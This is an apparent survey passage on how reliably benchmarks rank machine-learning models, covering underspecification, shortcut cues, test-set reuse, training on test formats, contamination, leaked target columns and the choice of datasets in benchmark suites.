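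D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. One of their examples is a standard epidemic model, in which β is the transmission rate and D is how long people stay infectious. Early case numbers grow at a rate of β - 1/D, so they can be used to estimate this difference but not β or D separately. Early cases grow by the same 25% a day whether β = 0.5 and D = 4 days or β = 0.35 and D = 10 days, so no amount of early data can show which pair is right. But the forecasts differ, with about 15% of the population infected at the peak in the first case and about 36% in the second.

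The cue-follower in the example above gains benchmark points from its shortcut, so the wrong model ranks higher. Underspecification harms a ranking differently, because the models score equally well on the benchmark and the choice between them is left to chance.

D'Amour and colleagues measured the effect on ImageNet by training a ResNet-50 network 50 times with different random seeds. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger network pretrained on Google's JFT-300M images, 30 times. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets. ObjectNet contains photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

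| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Runs of the same network with almost identical ImageNet accuracy differed by several points on pixelated images, and a run's ImageNet accuracy did not reliably predict its accuracy on altered images. But BiT led ResNet-50 by 10 points or more on every test, far more than the spread between runs. Underspecification therefore made the order of runs of the same network unpredictable, but its effect was too small to reverse the order of these two designs.

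The problem is more serious when all the candidates are similar. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 genetic scores for predicting pressure inside the eye. Groups of neighbouring genetic variants carry almost the same information, and each score used different representatives from these groups. The scores did about equally well on British people like those in the training data. Their ranking on this group correlated so weakly with their ranking on people of other backgrounds (Spearman's rho = 0.135) that it was almost useless for choosing which score to use on those people.

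### Does accuracy on old data predict accuracy on new data?

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that benchmark accuracy is usually a good guide to accuracy on other data, despite cases like these. They trained more than 3,000 models, from logistic regression and nearest neighbours (which copies the label of the most similar training examples) to modern neural networks. They tested each model on data from its training source and on data that differed in some way. They then rescaled the accuracies so that differences near 0% and 100% counted for more, and fitted a straight line relating the two.

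The line also fitted well on several kinds of new data besides rebuilt test sets. R², the share of the variation in the new scores that the line explains, was 0.99 when models trained on CIFAR-10 classified pictures taken from ImageNet. It was 0.98 for satellite images from later years. For wildlife photographs from new camera locations, it was 0.88 among models pretrained on ImageNet but only 0.54 among models trained from scratch. In experiments on several of the datasets, changing a model's settings, training time or number of training examples moved it along the line.

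Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. The clearest was Camelyon17, a set of breast-tissue images in which models look for tumours. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and the new test images came from a hospital not in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked more closely at Camelyon17 and found a trade-off between accuracy on the familiar hospitals and on the new one. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seed, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer for 1 to 10 passes through the data. For nearly every network, more passes tended to raise accuracy slightly on the familiar hospitals and lower it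 on the new one. They then trained sets of 24 last layers together, with a penalty for relying on the same features. These layers covered a wider range of accuracies and showed the trade-off much more clearly. Accuracy rose on both kinds of data up to a point, beyond which further gains on the familiar hospitals came with losses on the new one.

They argue that earlier studies missed such patterns because of the models they chose. When they plotted only the last layers trained for ten passes, with all ten networks together, the trade-off disappeared. The points formed a vertical line, with nearly equal accuracy on the familiar hospitals and very different accuracy on the new one. Keeping only the models with the best benchmark scores also hides the trade-off, because it excludes models that are less accurate on the benchmark but more accurate elsewhere.

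Teney and colleagues found inverse relations of varying strength on four of five further datasets. One of the clearest was on Waterbirds, whose makers had reversed the link between bird and background in the test images. Another was on summaries of scientific papers from different periods, which models had to sort into 172 subjects. For yearbook portraits, the relation was mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models. For hospital readmissions, it was mostly positive throughout.

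The choice of models can't explain the whole disagreement. Miller and colleagues also tested networks after every pass through the training data, and those networks stayed on the line for CIFAR-10 and its rebuilt version (R² = 0.99), so the kind of new data must matter too. Their pool also ranged from very weak to very strong models, and such a wide range raises the correlation by itself, as with the historical series of architectures. Teney and colleagues showed that trade-offs occur in real data, but they say it is hard to estimate how often. The line is usually reliable for choosing between a weak and a strong model, but it is less helpful for deciding how long to train one network for use at a new hospital.

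Theoretical results explain how the relation can become negative. Teney and colleagues proved that, in a simple linear model, adding a misleading feature lowers the error on the original data and, if the feature changes enough, raises it on the new data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that the combination of noisy data and irrelevant features can also make the two accuracies negatively correlated. A benchmark with random errors in its test labels can still rank models correctly, as the earlier example of noisy labels showed, but noise in the training data may change which models generalize.

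### Changing the background

A straight line between old and new accuracy may mean that the models don't rely on shortcuts, or that the new data contain the same shortcuts as the old. In the worked example, if the cue still agreed with the label in 95% of the new items, the model that follows the cue would stay ahead. Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) argued that the line appears when benchmarks preserve the association between cue and label, and that reversing this association should break the line. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (Li, 2026) describes this argument and reports an experiment relevant to it.

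Li cut eight kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and airplanes, out of photographs and pasted them onto eight kinds of background. He split 40 ImageNet classifiers into two equally strong halves. He gave each kind of object a different background and used the first half to find the pairing with the lowest average accuracy, which put airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. From the second half, he kept only the 14 classifiers whose accuracy barely changed when he pasted objects back onto their own backgrounds, and tested them on new photographs.

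Average accuracy was 50.3% on random pairings of object and background and 43.7% on the hardest pairing. Accuracy fell by about 23 points for airplanes and about 14 for trucks, which together accounted for roughly 70% of the overall drop. The order of the classifiers hardly changed. Of the 91 pairs of classifiers, 79 had a clear leader across all combinations of object and background, and none of these leaders was reliably more than 2 points behind on the hardest pairing. The classifiers with the lowest ImageNet accuracy lost the most, so in this test the ImageNet leaders relied less on backgrounds than the others.

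Li's result is good evidence that the broad ImageNet ranking holds on images with unusual backgrounds. It is weaker evidence about the order of models with similar scores, because the 40 classifiers ranged from 63% to 89% on ImageNet and the test for reversals was strict. Li also mentions two recent tests of models that handle both images and text. ORIC (2026) asks questions about photographs whose objects don't fit their surroundings, and Shift-Reliance Alignment (2026) edits an image so that a cue suggests the wrong answer.

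Text-only benchmarks can have shortcuts in their wording. Geirhos and colleagues describe a benchmark of arguments on which BERT could beat chance by looking for the word "not". McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen cite two studies in which models did far better than chance at language inference when shown only the second sentence of each pair. These models learned from training sets built the same way as the tests. General language models learn from much broader text, so they have less opportunity to pick up one benchmark's quirks. They could still benefit from habits that many question writers share, such as making the correct option the longest.

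### Checks before choosing a model

Several checks can expose a shortcut, and each has a different blind spot.

| Check | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Give a model only part of the input, such as the answer options without the question | A cue strong enough to earn a good score without doing the task | Whether the models being compared use that cue |
| Score items where a known cue agrees with the label separately from those where it conflicts | How much each model relies on that cue | Cues nobody has thought of |
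| Change the cue and keep the content | The effect of the cue on the same items | Other cues, and side effects of the editing |
| Test on data from a new source | Unknown cues that change there | Cues that the new source shares, and the reason for a fall |
| Train the same method several times | Behaviour that the benchmark leaves to chance | A shortcut that every run learns |

Scoring the two groups of items separately is the easiest check if the benchmark has enough conflicting items. A 1,000-item benchmark in which the cue agrees with the label 95% of the time has only 50 conflicting items. If two models disagree on 20% of those, the paired formula gives a 10-point difference between them a standard error of about 6 points, which is too large to show which model does better on these items. A 90-point difference, as in the worked example, would be obvious.

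Edited items can supply more conflicts, but the effect of the editing itself has to be checked. Li excluded 6 of 20 classifiers on the new photographs because pasting an object back onto its own background changed their number of correct answers too much. A test at a new hospital avoids this problem and can reveal cues that nobody suspected. However, it will miss a token that both hospitals use, so it is better to test at several new sites.

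Repeated training is useful mainly to developers comparing learning methods. A customer should test the actual model on offer, since a model from another training run might behave differently even with the same benchmark score.

A buyer who knows how two models do on both groups of items still needs to estimate how often the cue will be right in use. Suppose model X gets 96% where the cue agrees with the label and 60% where it conflicts, while model Y gets 92% and 80%. On a benchmark with 95% agreement, X leads by 94.2% to 91.4%. As with class coverage, X stays ahead only if the cue agrees with the label in more than 20/(4 + 20), or 83%, of cases in use. At 60% agreement, Y leads by 87.2% to 81.6%.

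## Overfitting to a benchmark through reuse, tuning and contamination

Developers can raise a model's benchmark score by more than the model has improved. They may repeatedly choose or adjust models based on their scores on the same test items, which is called test-set reuse. They may train a model on data that resemble the test, such as multiple-choice questions for a multiple-choice benchmark. The training data may also contain the test items or close copies of them, which is called contamination.

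As with shortcuts, inflated scores change the order of two models only if one gains more than the other:

observed lead of A over B = true lead + (inflation of A's score - inflation of B's score)

If B is truly 1 point better than A, but A's score is 4 points too high and B's only 1, A appears to lead by 2.

### Why theory warned against reuse

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, give the calculation behind the usual warning about reusing a test set. If developers fix k models before seeing any scores on n test items, no score is likely to be off by much more than √(log k / n). If they design each model after seeing the scores of earlier ones, the error can reach about √(k / n). With 1,000 models and 10,000 items, and ignoring constant factors, the error is 2.6 percentage points in the first case and 32 in the second.

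A competitor can exploit the second case without learning anything about the task. Suppose the test has 10,000 yes-or-no items and the competitor submits 1,000 sets of random answers. Each set scores within about one percentage point of 50%. The competitor flips every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, then takes the majority answer for each item. This combined entry will score about 60% on the test but only 50% on new items.

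Model builders rarely behave like this. They try changes they expect to work on any data, and they mostly want to know whether a change beat the previous best. In *The Ladder* (2015), Blum and Hardt showed that much better guarantees are possible if developers ignore every result that isn't an improvement. The paper proposed a leaderboard that posts a new score only when an entry clearly beats the earlier best.

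Another explanation, from Mania and colleagues, is that models make similar mistakes. They compared 66 ImageNet models in 2,145 pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. As with the luck of the top scorer, shared mistakes leave fewer opportunities for a result to arise by chance than the number of models implies.

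This similarity also reduces the standard error of one model's lead over another on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, from about 0.28 percentage points to 0.17 by the paired formula.

The validation set's size helps even more. By the standard calculation, developers could test 257,397 models on it with a 95% chance that every score would be within one point of its true value. Accounting for similarity between the models raises that number about fourfold. Both figures assume that developers chose the models before testing any of them. Mania and colleagues extended their proof to developers who react to scores, but only if a small set of models can represent everything those developers might have tried, which is hard to check.

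### Reuse on Kaggle

Competitions on Kaggle, a machine-learning platform, provide a natural experiment on test-set reuse. Kaggle splits each test set into a public part and a private part. Competitors submit answers for both without knowing which items belong to which part. They see only their public score until the competition ends, when the private score decides the winner. If competitors had overfitted to the public items, their public scores would be higher than their private ones.

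*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each, focusing on the 34 scored by accuracy. In the four of these with the most submissions (between 5,859 and 35,247), public and private accuracy were nearly equal. One of the four was a contest to predict insurance purchases, where public accuracy was about 1 point higher than private accuracy among the top tenth of entries.

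They also calculated how often a random split of the test items would produce gaps as large as the ones they saw. In most of the four competitions, large gaps were more common than chance would explain. These gaps were most common among the top tenth of entries and least common among the teams' first submissions. Reuse would produce this pattern, but the effects were small. With around 200,000 test items, even a tiny difference is statistically significant.

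Five of the 34 accuracy competitions had larger average gaps. One had not split its items at random. Another's roughly 4,000 test items were brain recordings from only seven people. The other three each had a public or private part with between 90 and 209 items. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for protection against reuse, but note that a firm recommendation would need broader study.

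They studied scores rather than changes in rank, because entries with nearly equal scores swap places by chance even if nobody has overfitted. They still concluded that reuse hadn't invalidated findings about which entries were among the best. This supports the broad order of a leaderboard but gives little evidence about the order of close rivals.

Kaggle results may also understate how much overfitting occurs in ordinary benchmark use. Kaggle competitors know that hidden items will decide the prize, so they have a reason not to chase public scores, which a company advertising its result on a public benchmark lacks.

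*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of the platform's first 15 years, is more pessimistic and warns that competitors can easily overfit a public leaderboard. But it illustrates the problem partly with the competitions that had the largest average gaps, so it shows that overfitting can happen but not how often.

### Small test sets are the exception

Hiding the items in a small test set doesn't fully prevent overfitting, because every published score reveals a little about them. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) mentions the ARC Prize, a competition in solving abstract puzzles. By 2024 its organizers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged the risk of overfitting. Each task is worth a full point, so an entrant who keeps every change that raises the score will keep many that raised it by luck.

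Blum and Hardt's leaderboard was designed to resist overfitting from repeated use of a test set, but *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a weakness in it that leads to severe overfitting when there are few test items.

*MS MARCO* (2021), a study of a search benchmark, examined the order of systems as well as their scores. The system that led the public leaderboard, which used 5,793 queries, had an expected rank of third or fourth on 45 private queries, depending on the scoring rule. The drop is consistent with overfitting, but 45 queries are too few to confirm it. Chance can only worsen the best system's expected rank, because the study computed that rank by repeatedly redrawing the queries, and no system can rank above first.

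### Training for the test task

Most language-model developers know which benchmarks people will use to judge their models. Some include question-and-answer data in pretraining, and others choose their training text by how much it improves benchmark scores. This makes models hard to compare, because some have had more training for the kind of task being tested than others. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, don't consider it cheating, since it doesn't involve training on the test items.

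"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compared 56 models that had not been trained to follow instructions, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. At equal pretraining computation, models trained after November 2023 did much better than older ones on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The gap almost disappeared after every model was fine-tuned on the same practice data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K.

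To check this explanation, they recreated the gap using only older models. They took two copies of each of the larger models, fine-tuned only one on the practice data, then gave both further practice. The table shows the average lead in percentage points.

| Comparison | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after equal fine-tuning | 0.5 | 0.5 |
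| Older models with practice over those without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after further fine-tuning for both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Much of newer models' advantage on MMLU seems to come from practice with its format. On two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, the usual test compares the probability a model assigns to each possible answer, without listing the options. Newer models had no significant lead on these tests. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, with the options listed, the newer models led by about as much as on MMLU. Memorized test items are unlikely to explain this lead, because it appeared when only the format changed.

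### Giving every model the same preparation

This may explain why language-model benchmarks contradict one another more than the older image benchmarks did. The architectures in the ImageNet studies were all trained on the same dataset, whereas each language model is trained on its own mix of data. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) tested whether the rankings would agree more if every model received the same preparation before the test.

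They tested 61 models from six families, none larger than 14 billion parameters, on 24 benchmarks that each had at least 1,000 training examples. They first tested every model as released, which they call direct evaluation. Then they fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark on up to 50,000 of that benchmark's training examples. They tried three learning rates and kept the version that did best on a separate validation set. This left 1,464 fine-tuned models, which they ran on the test items.

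The table gives the average Kendall's tau between the rankings on two benchmarks from the same field. The last row gives the average over all pairs of benchmarks.

| Field | Benchmarks | As released | After equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language understanding | 9 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 4 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Question answering | 5 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Physics, biology and chemistry | 2 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
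| Mathematics | 2 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Medicine | 2 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| All fields | 24 | 0.52 | 0.76 |

Equal preparation raised agreement for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in opposite orders fell from about 24% to about 12%. The largest outlier was NQ-Open, which asks factual questions without answer options. Its average tau with the other benchmarks rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

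Fine-tuning might have created this agreement, for instance by making all the models alike in some irrelevant way. To test this without a benchmark, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model, before any fine-tuning, predicted text written in 2025, after every model in the study had been released. Among models without instruction training, the ranking on this measure agreed with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning at an average tau of 0.78, so the agreement seems to reflect something the models already had. The average was only 0.51 for instruction-tuned models. Zhang and colleagues had expected a lower figure because instruction training tends to make models worse at predicting ordinary text.

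The wide range of model sizes makes high agreement easier to reach, as it did with the historical series of image architectures. The largest model had 200 times as many parameters as the smallest. After fine-tuning, a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and that factor rose with the amount of computation used in pretraining. The range of sizes can't explain the improvement, because both tests used the same 61 models. But someone choosing between two models of similar size and training shouldn't count on a tau of 0.76.

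Zhang and colleagues also dropped several benchmarks with odd results. On five of them, more than a fifth of the models didn't improve with fine-tuning, and on another the direct ranking conflicted with nearly all the others. Dropping the first five probably somewhat raised the measured agreement after fine-tuning.

### Performance and potential

Most people who use a language model never fine-tune it. Testing models after giving them all the same preparation, such as fine-tuning, ranks them by their potential, but a customer who uses a model as released needs to know how it performs in that state. Suppose model A scores 80% as released and 84% after fine-tuning, while model B scores 72% and 88%. A company that fine-tunes should choose B, but one that only writes prompts should choose A. If the prompt-writing company's work resembles the benchmark, how A got its 80% doesn't matter to that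 company.

Zhang and colleagues accept that direct evaluation is the right test of whether a model is ready to use. They defend measuring a model's potential on the grounds that no benchmark matches an application exactly, and that even benchmarks for the same skill rank models differently when the models are tested as released. They also note that many users adapt models to some degree.

The first two arguments show that a direct ranking is a poor guide to other tasks, but not that a ranking by potential would be a better guide for someone who can't fine-tune. If model A has practised multiple-choice questions, that practice may not help a customer who needs written reports. Model B's ability to improve with training won't help this customer either, because B will never get that training, so the customer needs a direct test on written reports.

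Potential is the better measure for a developer choosing a base model to build on, or a research group testing whether a new architecture is an advance. Even then, the amount of adaptation matters, so a hospital with 200 labelled examples can't assume that its models will rank as they do after training on 50,000. The method also can't be used for many commercial models, whose owners restrict fine-tuning, or for benchmarks published without training data.

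### Contamination and fresh test items

The most direct test for contamination is to write new items in the style of the old ones and compare the scores. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI did this for GSM8K by writing GSM1k, a set of more than 1,000 new problems. Some families of models did clearly worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time lost little. These unequal losses could have changed the order of closely ranked models.

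A more recent concern is the contamination of programming benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, a set of 500 software problems that had become a standard test. The problems and their solutions come from public code, which many developers use to train models. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. For some problems, each of the three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem.

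The benchmark also had faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems (about 82). In some cases the test required a particular function name that the problem description never mentioned, so it rejected correct solutions that used another name.

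These two faults reinforce each other, because a model that has memorized the original fix may produce the required name. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's written reasoning showed recall of a later release of the software, which had added the parameter the test checked for. Thirty-one tasks are worth 6.2 points on this benchmark, slightly more than the record's 6-point rise over the previous six months.

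This is good evidence that some scores were inflated, but much weaker evidence that the ranking was wrong. OpenAI found memorization in models from all three companies, and if it had raised their scores equally, the ranking would still be right. OpenAI didn't check whether the models ranked in the same order on fresh tasks as on SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It later audited SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If two models swap ranks between the two benchmarks, the cause could be memorization, differences between the tasks, or the faulty tests in each benchmark.

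### Leaked answers in linked tables

An experiment with business-style databases shows directly that leaked answers can change a ranking. In *Support-Set Target Leakage in Relational Foundation Models during In-Context Learning*, Upendra, Meyer and colleagues (2026) studied models that make predictions from several linked tables, such as customers and their orders. The user supplies labelled examples along with the new cases, and the model works out the task from those examples without being retrained.

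Upendra and colleagues gave the labelled examples extra columns derived from the correct answers, but left these columns out of the new cases. A real database can have the same fault if it records something about past customers that nobody could yet know about a new one. Unlike ordinary contamination, this leak often lowers scores, because a model that relies on such a column won't have it for the new cases.

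They compared a baseline model with four variants, each with one component changed, on 13 yes-or-no tasks. They tested each variant with leaked columns in the main table, in tables one or two links away, and in all of these places at once. They counted a reversal when a variant beat the baseline on clean data but did worse than it with the leak, or the other way round, and left out ties.

| Where the leaked columns were | Reversals | Comparisons without a tie |
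|---|---|---|
| Main table | 14 | 24 |
| One link away | 4 | 24 |
| Two links away | 6 | 24 |
| All of these | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 32 | 92 |

Some of the changes were large. On a task about the outcomes of medical studies, the baseline scored 0.514 in macro-F1 on clean data, compared with 0.399 for the TabICL variant. With leaked columns in the main table, the baseline scored 0.370 and the variant 0.539. Leaks in more distant tables had a median effect of about zero but still caused ten reversals, because results changed a lot on a few tasks and not at all on most.

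Near-ties don't explain all 32 reversals. When Upendra and colleagues counted only reversals with a gap of more than 0.005 both before and after the leak, 24 remained. Raising the threshold to 0.01 left 20, and raising it to 0.02 left 12.

The order of models reversed in 32 of 92 comparisons, about a third, but the researchers designed the leaks themselves, so this share doesn't estimate how often leaks reorder models in practice. Including ties would raise the number of comparisons to 208, and all 32 reversals came from five of the 13 tasks. The study used one fixed selection of labelled examples, so it can't show how many of the smaller reversals would have occurred with a different selection and no leak. In a separate test on sales data with suspect columns already in the database, the baseline's average score fell from 0.362 to 0.293, but that test didn't compare models.

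Finding the leak didn't reliably solve the problem. Automatic removal of suspicious columns missed some leaked ones and deleted some legitimate ones, and scores often did not return to their values without the leak.

### How to show that a ranking is distorted

To show that overfitting changed the order of two models, a study would need to show that one gained more than the other from reuse, tuning or contamination, and that the difference exceeded the true gap between them. The best starting point is to test the models on new items, collected in the same way as the old ones and after all the models finished training. The new items may be harder, as in the rebuilt ImageNet, and may lower weaker models' scores more. A suspect model's drop in score is therefore informative only when compared with the drops of models that had similar scores on the old items, preferably ones trained before the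 benchmark appeared.

The size of the old benchmark limits how small a distortion anyone can detect. If two models disagree on a share d of the items, the change in the lead between the old and new sets has a standard error of about

√(d / old items + d / new items)

With d = 0.20 and 500 old items, this never falls below 2.0 points, no matter how many new items the builders write. If 3 points of a model's lead came from memorization, that could therefore go undetected. But a buyer only needs to know which model is better now, and a large fresh set would still show that.

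Different causes call for different follow-up tests. If the cause is practice, the leader's advantage should shrink when every model gets the same fine-tuning or when the question format changes. If the cause is reuse, the gap between scores on old and fresh items should be larger for models whose builders checked their scores more often, and smaller for a team's first submission than for its last.

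One way to test for contamination is to divide the items by what the models remember. Suppose A leads B by 3 points on 500 items. If A can recite the solutions to 100 of them and leads by 15 points on those, but is level with B on the other 400, its whole lead comes from items it has seen. With d = 0.20, a 15-point lead on 100 items is about three and a half standard errors from zero, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The test can miss memories that a model uses but doesn't recite. It can also mislead if the remembered items are of a kind that A is good at, so it helps to check whether A also leads on fresh items of that kind.

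OpenAI questioned the three models and graded how much of each SWE-bench Verified task each model had memorized. Combining those grades with each model's task-by-task results would allow this comparison. OpenAI did not include reasoning models, so it would have to repeat the procedure on the versions that lead the rankings.

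## How many datasets a benchmark needs, and how varied

Many benchmarks are suites, which combine results from several datasets into one ranking. The number and choice of datasets can determine the winner even when nobody has overfitted to the test items.

### The benchmark lottery

Suppose three models get these scores on three tasks.

| Model | Reading | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
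| A | 90 | 60 | 70 |
| B | 75 | 80 | 60 |
| C | 70 | 72 | 82 |

B ranks first on a suite of reading and mathematics, with an average of 77.5. A ranks first on reading and programming with 80, and C ranks first on mathematics and programming with 77. All three suites look reasonable, but the winner depends on which one the builders happen to choose. Dehghani and colleagues called this problem the benchmark lottery in "The Benchmark Lottery" (2021), and argued that some models that narrowly beat the previous record do so because the choice of tasks favored them.

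Self-supervised methods train most of a network on unlabelled images. More than a hundred had appeared within two years, and most improved ImageNet accuracy by only about one point. In *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) tested whether such small leads survive on similar datasets. For each of 12 methods, they took a published ResNet-50 network, trained a final layer on labelled ImageNet images, and tested the network on ImageNet and five variants of it. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the rank among the 12 in brackets.

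| Method | ImageNet | Rebuilt ImageNet | Artworks and other renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 75.1 (1) | 61.4 (1) | 18.9 (7) | 19.2 (8) |
| SwAV | 75.0 (2) | 61.3 (2) | 18.7 (8) | 19.3 (7) |
| MoCo | 74.4 (3) | 61.1 (3) | 24.4 (1) | 26.1 (1) |
| BYOL | 73.1 (6) | 59.7 (6) | 20.6 (2) | 21.4 (3) |

Accuracy on ImageNet correlated at 0.99 with accuracy on the rebuilt test set and on a relabelled version of the original. It correlated at only about 0.6 with accuracy on renditions, on sketches and on a set of photographs chosen because networks misclassify them.

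Of the 66 pairs of methods, 17 were in a different order on the sketches than on ImageNet, and 13 of those included DINO or SwAV. Without these two methods, Kendall's tau between the two rankings would be 0.82 instead of 0.48. The ImageNet ranking was therefore a fair guide to most of the methods, but not to DINO and SwAV, the two a reader would have picked. Because the study used one published network per method, it can't show whether MoCo's advantage comes from the method or from how its developers trained that network.

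Even when all the datasets are combined, which method ranks first depends on how the scores are averaged. When Ozbulak and colleagues weighted each dataset by its number of images, MoCo came first and a method called OBoW came seventh. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, OBoW came first because it scored 3.3% on the misleading photographs, where the other methods scored between 1.1% and 2.4%.

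### Changing the mix of items

A single benchmark can also contain a mixture of subjects. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) presents BenchHub, a collection of 839,000 items from 54 benchmarks in ten languages. A language model labelled each item by subject, required skill and whether it concerns a particular culture. Among the English items, 65% fell outside the subjects their benchmark was meant to cover. Even benchmarks of general ability differ in their mix of subjects. Humanities and social science make up about a quarter of the questions in Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, but more than half of MMLU.

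The study tested 15 open models. 29.5% of model pairs ranked in a different order on science items than on art and sports items (Kendall's tau of 0.41). The study also drew 100 test sets of 1,000 items for each of four mixes: a random draw, a draw balanced by subject, and two that copied the subjects of existing benchmarks. A model's average accuracy differed by 3.39 points between its best and worst mix in English, and by 4.95 points in Korean.

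The ranks shifted too. In English, a model's rank differed significantly between two mixes in 53% of comparisons. But with 100 test sets per mix, even a small change in average rank can be significant, so this figure doesn't show how many models would swap places in a typical test.

A more practical experiment used test sets built for particular uses. The set for a legal chatbot contained legal questions that needed reasoning and a written answer. Qwen3-30B ranked first on it and Qwen3-Next-80B second, but a general set balanced by subject reversed their order. The two may have been nearly equal, but the smaller model would probably be cheaper to run. For a guide to traditional Korean arts, the specialized and general sets had the same top model but different models in third place.

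### Estimating agreement with an ideal ranking

One way to find out how many datasets a stable ranking needs is to compare the rankings from two independently built suites. *STRABLE* (2026) comes close to this with 108 real tables that contain both text and numbers, from fields such as commerce, food and infrastructure. It compares 445 pipelines, most of which combine a method for turning text into numbers with a method for making predictions from those numbers.

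The researchers drew two groups of tables with no table in common, ranked the pipelines on each group, and calculated tau between the two rankings. They repeated this for many random groups of different sizes. Since the groups couldn't exceed 54 tables each, they fitted a curve to the results and extended it to 108. They also estimated how well the ranking would agree with one based on an unlimited supply of similar tables.

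| Comparison | Expected tau | Pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| Two suites of 54 tables | 0.86 | 7% |
| Two suites of 108 tables | 0.90 | 5% |
| One suite of 108 tables and the ideal ranking | 0.93 | 3.5% |

A suite agrees better with the ideal ranking than with another suite because the ideal ranking has no sampling error. Two suites contradict each other almost twice as often as one suite contradicts the ideal ranking when models are far apart, but hardly more often when models are nearly tied. For suites of this size, the researchers derived an average factor of about 1.41 over all pairs of models. So if agreement between two suites falls 0.10 short of perfect, a suite's agreement with the ideal ranking falls about 0.07 short.

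Doubling the number of tables reduced the disagreement between suites from 0.14 to 0.10, which fits the square-root rule for test items. By that rule, halving the disagreement takes four times as many datasets, and two groups of 14 tables would have a tau of about 0.73. That is not far from the 0.68 that Burzer and colleagues measured between two groups of 14 wearable-sensor datasets.

The method can't correct for kinds of data missing from the collection, because the ideal ranking is an average over tables like those already in it. The six food tables, which include many product reviews, agreed with the full ranking at a tau of only 0.27, clearly less than random groups of six did. The researchers also compared rankings from the third of the tables with the fewest words per cell and the third with the most. Tau was 0.09, while the square-root rule predicts about 0.83 for two random groups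 of that size.

Only five of the 108 tables consist mainly of free text. On those five, pipelines that encoded the text with large language models entered the top ten, although simpler encoders did better overall. Adding another 100 tables of short names and codes would raise the estimated agreement with the ideal ranking, but someone whose tables contain long reports would learn little from them.

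### Choosing a few datasets

If many datasets lead to similar rankings, a few well-chosen ones might replace the whole suite. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (Gusev and Zaytsev, 2026) compares methods that select whole datasets, unlike the micro-benchmarks described earlier, which select single items. These methods use descriptions of the datasets, such as statistics of the data or a short text about the task, which a program turns into lists of numbers. They don't require results from any of the models being compared.

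One method, farthest-first selection, starts with the dataset whose description is farthest from the average. It then repeatedly adds the dataset that is farthest from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen. The selected datasets spread out over the range of descriptions, so every other dataset should have a fairly similar one among them. Some other methods divide the datasets into clusters and take the most central one from each, while others use rules from the design of experiments.

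On 112 time series classification datasets, the best method used only five datasets to rank 35 models, and its ranking had a Spearman's rho of 0.95 with the full ranking. The next table shows how many datasets a typical method needed for a rho of at least 0.90. The cautious figure uses the unfavourable end of the confidence interval instead of the average.

| Field | Datasets in full suite | Models | Needed on average | Cautious figure |
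|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time series | 112 | 35 | 5 | 11 |
| Language tasks | 57 | 31 | 5.5 | 12 |
| Recommender systems | 30 | 9 | 15 | More than 20 |

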